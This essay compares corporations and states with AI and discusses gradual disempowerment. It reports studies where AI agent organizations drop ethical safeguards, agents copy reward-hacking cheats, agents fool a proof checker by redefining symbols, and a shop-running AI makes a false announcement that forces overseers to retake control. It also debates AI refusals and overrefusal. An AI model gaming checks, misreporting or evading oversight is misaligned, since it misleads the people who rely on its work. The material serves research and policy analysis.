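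An AI system that could improve its own design might then be better at making the next improvement. Genewein and colleagues explain why this could lead to faster growth than exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. If an AI's ability grew at 10% a year now, at 20% a year once it had doubled, and so on in proportion, it would in theory double in five years and become infinite in ten. No real system can do that, and growth usually slows long before it gets close. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when it will meet such limits.

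For now, the companies that train AI models decide when to change them. An AI developer is therefore an unusual corporation, because it can improve the thinking of much of its workforce and use that workforce to help with the next improvement. The difference Yudkowsky identified between companies and AI may become a difference between companies with human staff and companies with AI staff.

### Coordination, rivals and refusal

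People in a company have their own aims, which can conflict with the company's. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution, and employees who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive for their company would take most of the risk and get little of the benefit. Yudkowsky expected the copies of a superintelligence to cooperate perfectly. Copies of one model at least share the same training, which should reduce such conflicts, but each copy still has to find out what the others have learned since they started work. The copies may also share the same mistakes, so agreement among 10,000 copies can be much weaker evidence than agreement among 10,000 people.

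Companies also face rivals of similar strength, as well as governments, customers and suppliers. Yudkowsky worried that an AI project with a two-month lead over its nearest rival might turn that lead into an overwhelming advantage if its system could improve itself quickly enough. As of late 2026 this hasn't happened. Several developers have systems of broadly similar ability, so in this respect today's AI is still more like a corporation than like the system Yudkowsky imagined.

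The last difference is that employees can refuse orders. Yudkowsky notes that tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their employees might still balk at being turned into paperclips. This protects outsiders much less than it protects employees, because staff have often gone along with harming other people. This protection is also weaker in states than in companies, since soldiers regularly obey orders that are likely to get them killed. An AI has no life or family to protect in the way an employee does, so it would need some other reason to refuse a harmful order.

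Chesterman thinks the analogy between corporations and AI fails because corporations consist of people and we can ultimately trace their decisions to someone. That is true in principle, but having people inside an organization only makes accountability possible. No one was held adequately accountable for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, for example.

### Are large AI models agents at all?

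Yudkowsky's list compares corporations and advanced AI as two kinds of agent. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject that starting point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*. One of them, Cosma Shalizi, had earlier described markets and bureaucracies as inhuman information-processing systems. The article presents a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, as a new social technology. Like print, markets and bureaucracies, it summarizes and reorganizes information that some people have produced so that others can use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

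On this view, an agent has to perceive a changing world, revise its beliefs about it and come up with new goals, which large models don't do. Farrell and colleagues accept that a future AI system could be an agent, but they think worrying about superintelligent agents distracts from questions about who gains power and who loses work. People eventually developed libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and Farrell and colleagues would like AI to get similar attention.

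But developers now build agents around these models. The AI that translated Bun had to keep track of the code, work toward a program that ran, and make changes to get there. That seems to meet List's conditions for agency, which are working beliefs, working goals and the ability to act on both. *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell* records a talk in Oxford in 2026 at which Farrell apparently called current systems "pseudo-agentic". The writer, working from memory, thought one of his reasons was that they struggled to manage a calendar. That is weak evidence against agency, since many people struggle with calendars too. The same notes complain that Farrell was too quick to dismiss the possibility of human-level AI soon.

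Evans, one of the four, has since put much more emphasis on agents. He and his colleagues expect billions of people and AI agents to work together in institutions with defined roles, like those of judges and juries in a court. They also write that a corporation or state already "acts with collective agency that no individual member can fully control."

Farrell and Shalizi still hold the original view. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that although developers use optimization to train language models, the models aren't optimizers. Optimization also couldn't settle the choices a bureaucracy faces between goals that have no common measure. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help.

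This is a better argument against treating today's models as paperclip maximizers than against treating them as agents. Yudkowsky doesn't think that companies or people consistently maximize anything either, so today's models and companies may resemble each other more than either resembles a paperclip maximizer. Being a social technology also doesn't rule out being an agent. List argues that some companies, which are ways of organizing people, are also agents.

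### Have we already lived safely with superhuman agents?

Some people conclude from the comparison that we can manage advanced AI because we have managed corporations. Katja Grace makes the best case for this in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by replacing AI with corporations in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human goals, can do things that no individual can, and seek power. By the same reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future and make it about as bad as an empty universe. Hardly anyone believes this about corporations, so the argument seems to prove too much.

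Grace considers the reply that corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to destroy the world. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to mention these things and show that AI is different. That is fair, and Yudkowsky's list largely does this. But the list also makes the comparison with corporations much less reassuring. If corporations have been tolerable because they are slow, hard to copy and full of people who might refuse, we can learn little from their record about a system without those limits. Grace doesn't claim that AI is safe, and considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

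Institutions also have a worse record if we include governments. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the most powerful human organizations are states, and that some have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Companies might have built such weapons too if governments had let them. Our survival so far doesn't show that living with states has been safe.

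### Is AI a distraction from corporations?

Others conclude nearly the opposite, that corporations are the real danger and fear of AI is a distraction. Many readers took this to be the point of Ted Chiang's essay comparing the paperclip maximizer with Silicon Valley. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is imaginary. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that we will never build any others.

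Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to illustrate capitalism's dangers. On that reading, the essay doesn't depend on AI being harmless, and Alexander's reply doesn't address its argument. But anyone who calls AI a distraction needs a separate argument that dangerous AI is impossible, unlikely or far away. Those claims were easier to believe in 2017 than they are now. Concerns about capitalism and AI also overlap, because the most advanced AI systems come from corporations under pressure to make money.

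### Can institutions show how goals go wrong?

A more modest use of the comparison treats institutions as slow-motion examples of how a system can come to pursue the wrong thing. Alexander accepts this much, describing corporations and future superintelligences as "non-human optimizers" that can know what people value without having any reason to act on it. For instance, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has little incentive to encourage it.

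Farrell and Shalizi give an example from China, where central officials have judged provincial officials partly by figures such as economic growth. The provincial officials learned to manipulate the figures, and their superiors looked for better ones. Similarly, an AI that developers train by rewarding a high score may learn to get the score without doing what they wanted. This comparison holds despite Yudkowsky's critique because it requires only that someone reward a measure that can improve without progress toward the goal. Companies and governments don't have to be fast, superintelligent or single-minded for it to apply.

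Some institutional failures carry over less well. Michels's party officials clung to their posts partly because they would otherwise have had to return to factory work, a motive that an AI agent doesn't have. Holme recommends giving up analogies with human society altogether, because developers may soon take AI in directions that no longer resemble it. That seems too strict when we can identify the cause of a failure and check whether an AI system shares it. We also need to check whether the remedies carry over. Chinese officials had years to notice that the growth figures were unreliable, but an AI that works much faster than they did could do a lot of damage before anyone looked at its results.

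## What ties institutions to human interests, and does AI staffing loosen it?

Companies and governments are starting to give AI systems work that people used to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as a result, even if no AI system ever tries to take power. Each step could be one that a sensible manager or minister would choose.

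### The argument in six claims

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies and states, that broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them on purpose, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
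4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company can spend money to change the law, for instance, and then make more money under the new law.
6. If enough systems drift together, people could lose the ability to influence what happens, and eventually even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system gives people what they want. They don't claim that today's institutions are just or please everyone.

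Explicit alignment comes from what people do to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the degree to which an institution serves people because it can't function without their work and consent. Cafés sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

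The two kinds overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it only works if the employer needs the strikers.

### How a firm stops needing people

Suppose Tamar Bread, the invented bakery in Plymouth, still pays its twelve human staff £350,000 a year in total. A rival rents software and machines that do the same work for £150,000, so it can cut its prices until Tamar loses money. Tamar's owners may want to keep their bakers, but they have to copy the rival or close unless enough customers will pay extra for bread made by people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same point about companies that would prefer to keep their employees. As in Hannan and Freeman's theory, the industry can change without any owner changing her mind, because the owners who refuse to replace their staff go out of business.

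Once AI replaces a bakery's bakers, nobody can demand a safer oven by threatening to walk out. If the owners start adding alum to the dough, no baker will be there to tell the neighbours.

Tamar still needs customers, which protects anyone who can pay, but most people pay out of their wages. Twelve bakers buy very little of Tamar's bread, so it loses almost no sales by dismissing them. If every employer in Plymouth does the same, all the shops lose customers, but no single firm has a reason to prevent this. What the economy produces would then depend more on spending by people who own assets or receive money from the state, and perhaps by companies with no people in them, if the law allows those.

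In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities while the economy grows quickly.

### How a state stops needing people

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight, and mostly obey without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made governments more responsive. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

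AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies produce most of the country's income, the government can fund itself by taxing them. If machines do the policing, it depends less on police officers' willingness to fire on a crowd. Competition also pushes governments to replace people, because a state that keeps them in its army and ministries may fall behind one that doesn't. People could be left out even without the alliance between states and AIs that Runciman worried about.

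The best real comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. They tend to be less answerable to those citizens. Norway is an exception. It had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its voters still control the government. This suggests votes can protect people even when the state doesn't need their taxes. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians for nearly everything except the oil money.

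Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds to make up for lost wages would move the problem to the state. People would rely on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on them. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up, argues that readers often accept the economic part of the argument but avoid the parts about states and culture.

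### What staff can refuse to do

On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but they showed the public that two of the government's most senior lawyers thought the order was wrong. After an outcry, Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks and resigned the following August.

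Employees have also stopped a company from continuing a project. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google had reason to listen, because AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But the military could use other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

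In both cases, refusal worked because it drew publicity and because replacing the people who refused took effort. It slowed things down, but someone else had to use that time to act.

### Could an AI official do the same?

The AI company Anthropic has tried to build something like this into its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

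To do what Richardson did, an AI official would have to recognize that the order was improper, which would be difficult if somebody had divided the job into small, harmless-looking tasks and given each to a separate copy. It would also have to keep refusing under pressure. Then somebody outside would have to find out, and on this point the constitution requires less than what Richardson did. Its absolute prohibitions forbid Claude to take part in the worst acts but don't require it to prevent them, and a model that declines quietly may leave no public trace.

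An AI official is also easier to replace. A government might be able to switch to a more obedient model in minutes, whereas Nixon took an evening to find a lawyer who would obey him.

Copies of one model may all react alike, which could make leaks less likely. Suppose an unlawful scheme needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If 100 identical copies replace them and all react in the same way, the chance is only 5%. Real officials share bosses and fears, so 99.4% is too high, but a varied staff is still more likely to include someone who talks. Uniformity could also make a refusal more complete. If Ruckelshaus and Bork had been copies of Richardson, all three would have refused. Experiments are needed to show how teams of AI agents actually behave.

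An AI official that always refused doubtful orders would cause its own problems. An AI benefits office might stop paying people whenever a rule was unclear, much as officials refused Bernt Balchen citizenship because nobody could blame them for it. Anthropic warns that refusing too much has serious downsides. A model that refuses reliably also gives power to whoever trained it. Anthropic's questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate are sensible, such as whether it is open and whether courts and voters can check it. But if a ministry ran entirely on Claude, a private company's answers to those questions could block an elected minister.

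If the AI never refused an order, the office would serve whoever controlled the AI. Weber thought an invading army only had to replace the top officials to make a bureaucracy work for it. With obedient AI, the army might not have to replace even them if it had the passwords.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, points out that we normally reserve conscientious objection for beings with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Whether Claude has such commitments matters for deciding whether to respect its refusals, but it matters less for whether refusals can restrain an institution, because they do so as long as nobody carries out the order.

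### Drafting and deciding

How much of this has happened depends on whether AI systems in an office draft or decide. A system is drafting if a person can reject its work and has time to consider doing so. If its output takes effect unless somebody steps in, it is deciding. A person's signature doesn't show which is happening, because an official who has to review 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

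A German credit agency said that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software, though not modern AI, to decide whether people had received too much in benefits. It relied on averaged income figures and cut out most of the checking that government staff had previously done. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often unlawfully, and continued despite objections from some staff. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents could now raise debts, refuse benefits or cancel licences without legal grounds, faster than any accountable official could review these decisions, and that it might be impossible to show who had made them.

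### How far had AI staffing gone by late 2026?

The US government publishes one of the most detailed records of AI use. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth came from clearer reporting rules. In 445 of these uses, or about 12%, AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome that could seriously affect people. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses had not gone past the pilot stage.

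These figures count uses, so a chatbot that ten people try counts as much as a system that handles a million claims. The agencies also decide where drafting ends and deciding begins. Between 2024 and 2025 they removed 32 uses from the high-risk category, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. They removed more than half of these because AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. But if an agent reads reports in the order the software suggests, its ranking determines which threats wait.

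Other rich countries mostly use AI to help officials. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI somewhere in government. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, but Germany and the United States didn't take part in the survey.

| Use of AI in government, 2023–24 | Share of 36 OECD countries |
| --- | --- |
| Internal processes | 86% |
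| Public services | 75% |
| Generative AI to support officials, for example by drafting or searching | 56% |
| Policymaking | 36% |

This survey ended before AI agents became common. In September 2026, officials from several governments wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that systems were moving from supporting decisions to acting on a government's behalf, and that their abilities were developing faster than the controls on them. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal government's operations and services to AI agents within two years, according to a news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026).

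A staff shortage can have the same effect as competition. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that at an October 2026 conference, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the people to keep a human involved in every AI task. He wanted AI agents to do the work with as few permissions as possible and report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, disagreed and wanted to keep people involved.

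Companies don't have to publish inventories like the federal one, so it is harder to tell how many of their decisions AI makes. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. That share includes firms that use AI however little, and it predates the large groups of AI agents that some software engineers were directing by mid-2026. Companies can also go back to using people after replacing them with AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it began hiring people again because the quality had suffered.

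AI already does a lot of drafting and makes some decisions, but at the end of 2026 governments still couldn't function without their staff. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly a forecast.

### Won't the owners and voters still be human?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But it argues that because people own the companies and the machines, all the income goes to human owners if AIs earn nothing, and governments can tax whatever AIs do earn. It also questions whether the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose power without noticing, since truthful AI would warn them and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The reply therefore estimates that a small group of people ending up with nearly all the power is about ten times as likely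 as everyone losing it while AI does what its developers intend.

Kulveit replied in the discussion that owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, so these arguments depend even more on the state. He also doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. He argued that the person nominally in charge of a large organization is often more like its servant, and that an AI loyal to the organization may not be loyal to that person.

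Another reader objected to the royal example because Charles I was beheaded before English kings lost their powers. This is a good argument against the idea that people would lose power quietly. But ownership can separate from control without violence. For example, a pension fund owns part of Aldous Lamps, and the future pensioners whose money it invests have never chosen which lamps the company makes.

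Both sides think that most people could lose influence over governments and companies. They mainly disagree about whether the few at the top would lose theirs too. The argument is weaker for those few, because it requires powerful people to give up control when they have strong reasons to keep it and AI to help them keep it.

### Dependence on people has also sustained cruelty

The slaves in Weber's example were indispensable but had no power, because their owners forced them to work. An institution's dependence on people protects only those who can withhold what it needs, and does little for outsiders whom the institution doesn't need.

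Staff may also fail to use the power they have. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot around 1,500 people that day.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human-run systems have committed genocide. They answer that those systems still needed people, who kept some influence over them, and that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is true of some regimes, but foreign armies often ended them, and the collapse didn't help their victims. The argument is stronger as a claim about the worst case, since a cruel state that needed nobody would have even fewer limits.

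### Might AI officials serve the public better?

Michels described party officials who wanted to keep their posts, and Niskanen described bureaucrats who wanted bigger budgets. A well-aligned AI official needn't want either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Although most of the department's leaders did not refuse to send the Robodebt letters, an AI that cared about the law might have.

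Kulveit responded by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, the people in office may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. The systems could instead serve the law and the voters, as good civil servants do. That would be much better than either, but someone would still have to decide what the law requires in a disputed case and replace the AI if it gets this wrong.

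### Can rules keep people necessary?

A law could reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule raises expenses or slows work, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries without the rule may gain an advantage. Enforcement is also patchy so far. Only 39% of the countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before a government AI system goes into use, and 31% audit systems afterwards.

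A law requiring an army to employ soldiers is also a weaker safeguard than the army's practical need for them, because someone can change the law. An army that can't fight without soldiers has to keep their loyalty whatever the law says.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how governments might lose the ability to overrule AI. In the simulation, this ability fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with them. In the model, lost skill leads to more delegation, which leads to more lost skill, so the figures illustrate the argument without testing it. Sahoo recommends deliberately slow human decision-making on important questions, because people lose skills they don't use.

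A reader quoted on LessWrong's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence than a few cases such as the rentier states. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse. He argues that they leave out the conflict and organized resistance that usually accompany big technological changes, and that people may react strongly to AI long before it can replace them.

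That is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and explain how these could backfire. But Jedlička is right that they say little about who would resist and how. Timing matters, because workers have far more leverage if they strike while their employer still needs them, as Google needed its engineers in 2018, than if they strike after AI has replaced them.

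## How do organizations staffed by AI agents behave?

Kulveit and colleagues had to argue mostly from history, because at the start of 2025 there were hardly any AI-run institutions to study. Since then, researchers have put teams of AI agents to work in simulated firms and let AI agents manage a few real shops. An AI organization consists of several AI agents that have different roles and communicate to achieve a shared goal. The organizations in these experiments are small and short-lived, but researchers can run the same one fifty times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a government ministry.

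### A simulated consultancy and a software team

The Anthropic study *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents also behaves well. The researchers gave the same twelve jobs to a single agent and to organizations of copies of the same model.

Ten of the jobs went to a consultancy of AI agents, who play managers, specialists and interns and email each other until one of them writes the business proposal a client has requested. Shen and colleagues based the requests on cases in which ten US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client is a regional bank that wants a bigger market share and higher profits. Its request is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender that pursued the same aims partly by charging Black and Hispanic borrowers more,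 and paid over $300 million to settle. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave the single agent the list of roles and had it imagine the consultants' discussion before writing.

A software team did the other two jobs. In this team, a manager agent divides the work among coding agents, which approve each other's code. One job is to write a program that picks the 50 news articles that will get the most views from a collection. False stories in the collection tend to get more views. The other is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, and the program should keep both the cost and the number of missed cases low.

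With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals for ethics, using criteria from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations averaged 0.42 and the single agents 0.85. Crowdworkers scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and their averages were 0.38 for the organizations and 0.72 for the single agents. They were told to judge what a proposal would do if carried out, so cautious wording alone shouldn't have earned a high score.

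Some of the gap comes from refusals. A single agent sometimes turned the job down, so it scored perfectly on ethics and poorly on business. Organizations did this less often, even when some of their agents refused, because the willing agents stopped emailing the others and passed their work to each other. Suppose each of eight agents had an independent 50% chance of refusing, and those willing could always finish the job. The organization would turn down only one job in 256, compared with half for a single agent. Selection can produce this result without anyone intending it, as in Hannan and Freeman's populations of firms.

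Refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap, though. On the grader's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations overall, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. On a request about selling more painkillers, the single agents that accepted the task averaged 5.16, and the organizations averaged 3.42.

Shen and colleagues did not need a grader for the software team, because they could run its programs on new data and count the false stories and missed cases. The gaps for this team were smaller, at about 0.15, and harder to interpret as misconduct, at least for sepsis. A hospital that treated everybody would miss no cases but would far exceed its budget, so somebody has to decide how much caution the budget allows.

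### How the ethics got lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong, and describe two mechanisms.

When a manager agent divides a job, each of the other agents sees mainly its own piece, so it tends to follow a constraint only if someone writes it into that piece. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches worked without considering ethics. A single agent, which saw the whole job, always considered ethics. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. The organizations almost always left these out.

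Copies of one model therefore don't always react alike, unlike the hundred identical officials in the earlier calculation. Giving the copies different jobs was enough to make some object and others not.

But the objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then dropped the senders from the correspondence. In the software team, reviewers yielded too easily. In one run, an agent devised a method of choosing articles that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues found that more review alone did not close the gap.

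This explanation rests on reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the scores. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents and structures ranging from a strict hierarchy to none at all, and the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these features. That fits the explanation, because any division of labour gives agents a partial view.

### Does the gap appear with other models?

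Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how much lower the organizations scored than single agents on ethics, and how much higher on business goals, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
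| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap nearly closed because the organizations behaved more ethically, while single agents scored about the same as before. In the news task, the newer model made organizations and single agents more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed. Where the ethics gap nearly closed, the organizations' business advantage also nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of their effectiveness had come from doing things a single agent wouldn't do.

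OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in an organization. GPT-5-mini did better business alone because, in an organization, its agents had trouble sending emails in the right format. Claude's constitution may be the wrong standard for these models, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. They found differences in only some scenarios.

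The study shows that an organization can behave badly even when the model staffing it is well behaved, but it gives little idea of how often this happens. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison using the leading models of late 2026, though researchers have found other problems in newer models.

### Cheating that spreads

One problem is that an agent may copy a colleague's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning whatever answer the test expected.

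Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and wrote down the design and predictions of each one beforehand. In most of them, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results come from several of the experiments, all with an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted anything | 33% |
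| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid found that the jump from 7% to 33% came from a sentence in the team's instructions, not from working in a team. The sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Like the Chinese officials who manipulated their growth figures, the agents were responding to what the system rewarded.

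An accepted cheat might then spread because agents take its acceptance as permission or because they learn from it how to pass. Both probably matter, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, but many copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and no label marked any code as accepted. The share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating by the last round. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed a cheat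 labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if the same cheat had no label.

The habit of cheating didn't last long. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared. The notes passed on very little of the habit, unlike the files in Weber's bureaucracy, from which a successor learns the office's ways. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

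About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid mentions another team's study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

A bad method can last longer if the organization stores it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical statements. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the proof checker accepted something trivial in place of the real statement. The platform automatically added each accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fakes. According to the technology site tbreak,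 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents, more than the share that cheated, objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits suggested by other agents, including some exploits shared on a message board. It points out that an agent would probably find the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have led fewer agents to cheat than it seems.

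### Shops run by AI

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. After these changes, the shop rarely lost money in a given week. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures give staff a kind of institutional memory.

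Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. At one point the shopkeeper announced that a member of Anthropic's staff had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

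Andon Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on the shop, has since opened larger businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input, but people have done a lot to keep these businesses going.

In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. Soon after the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that about $62,000 was left after about four months. The shop had taken in roughly $25,000, less than the $26,000 it had spent on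 running the AI.

Luna had also wanted to have no price tags and make customers phone it for each price. The staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which one staff member, Felix Carson, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. He also called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off.

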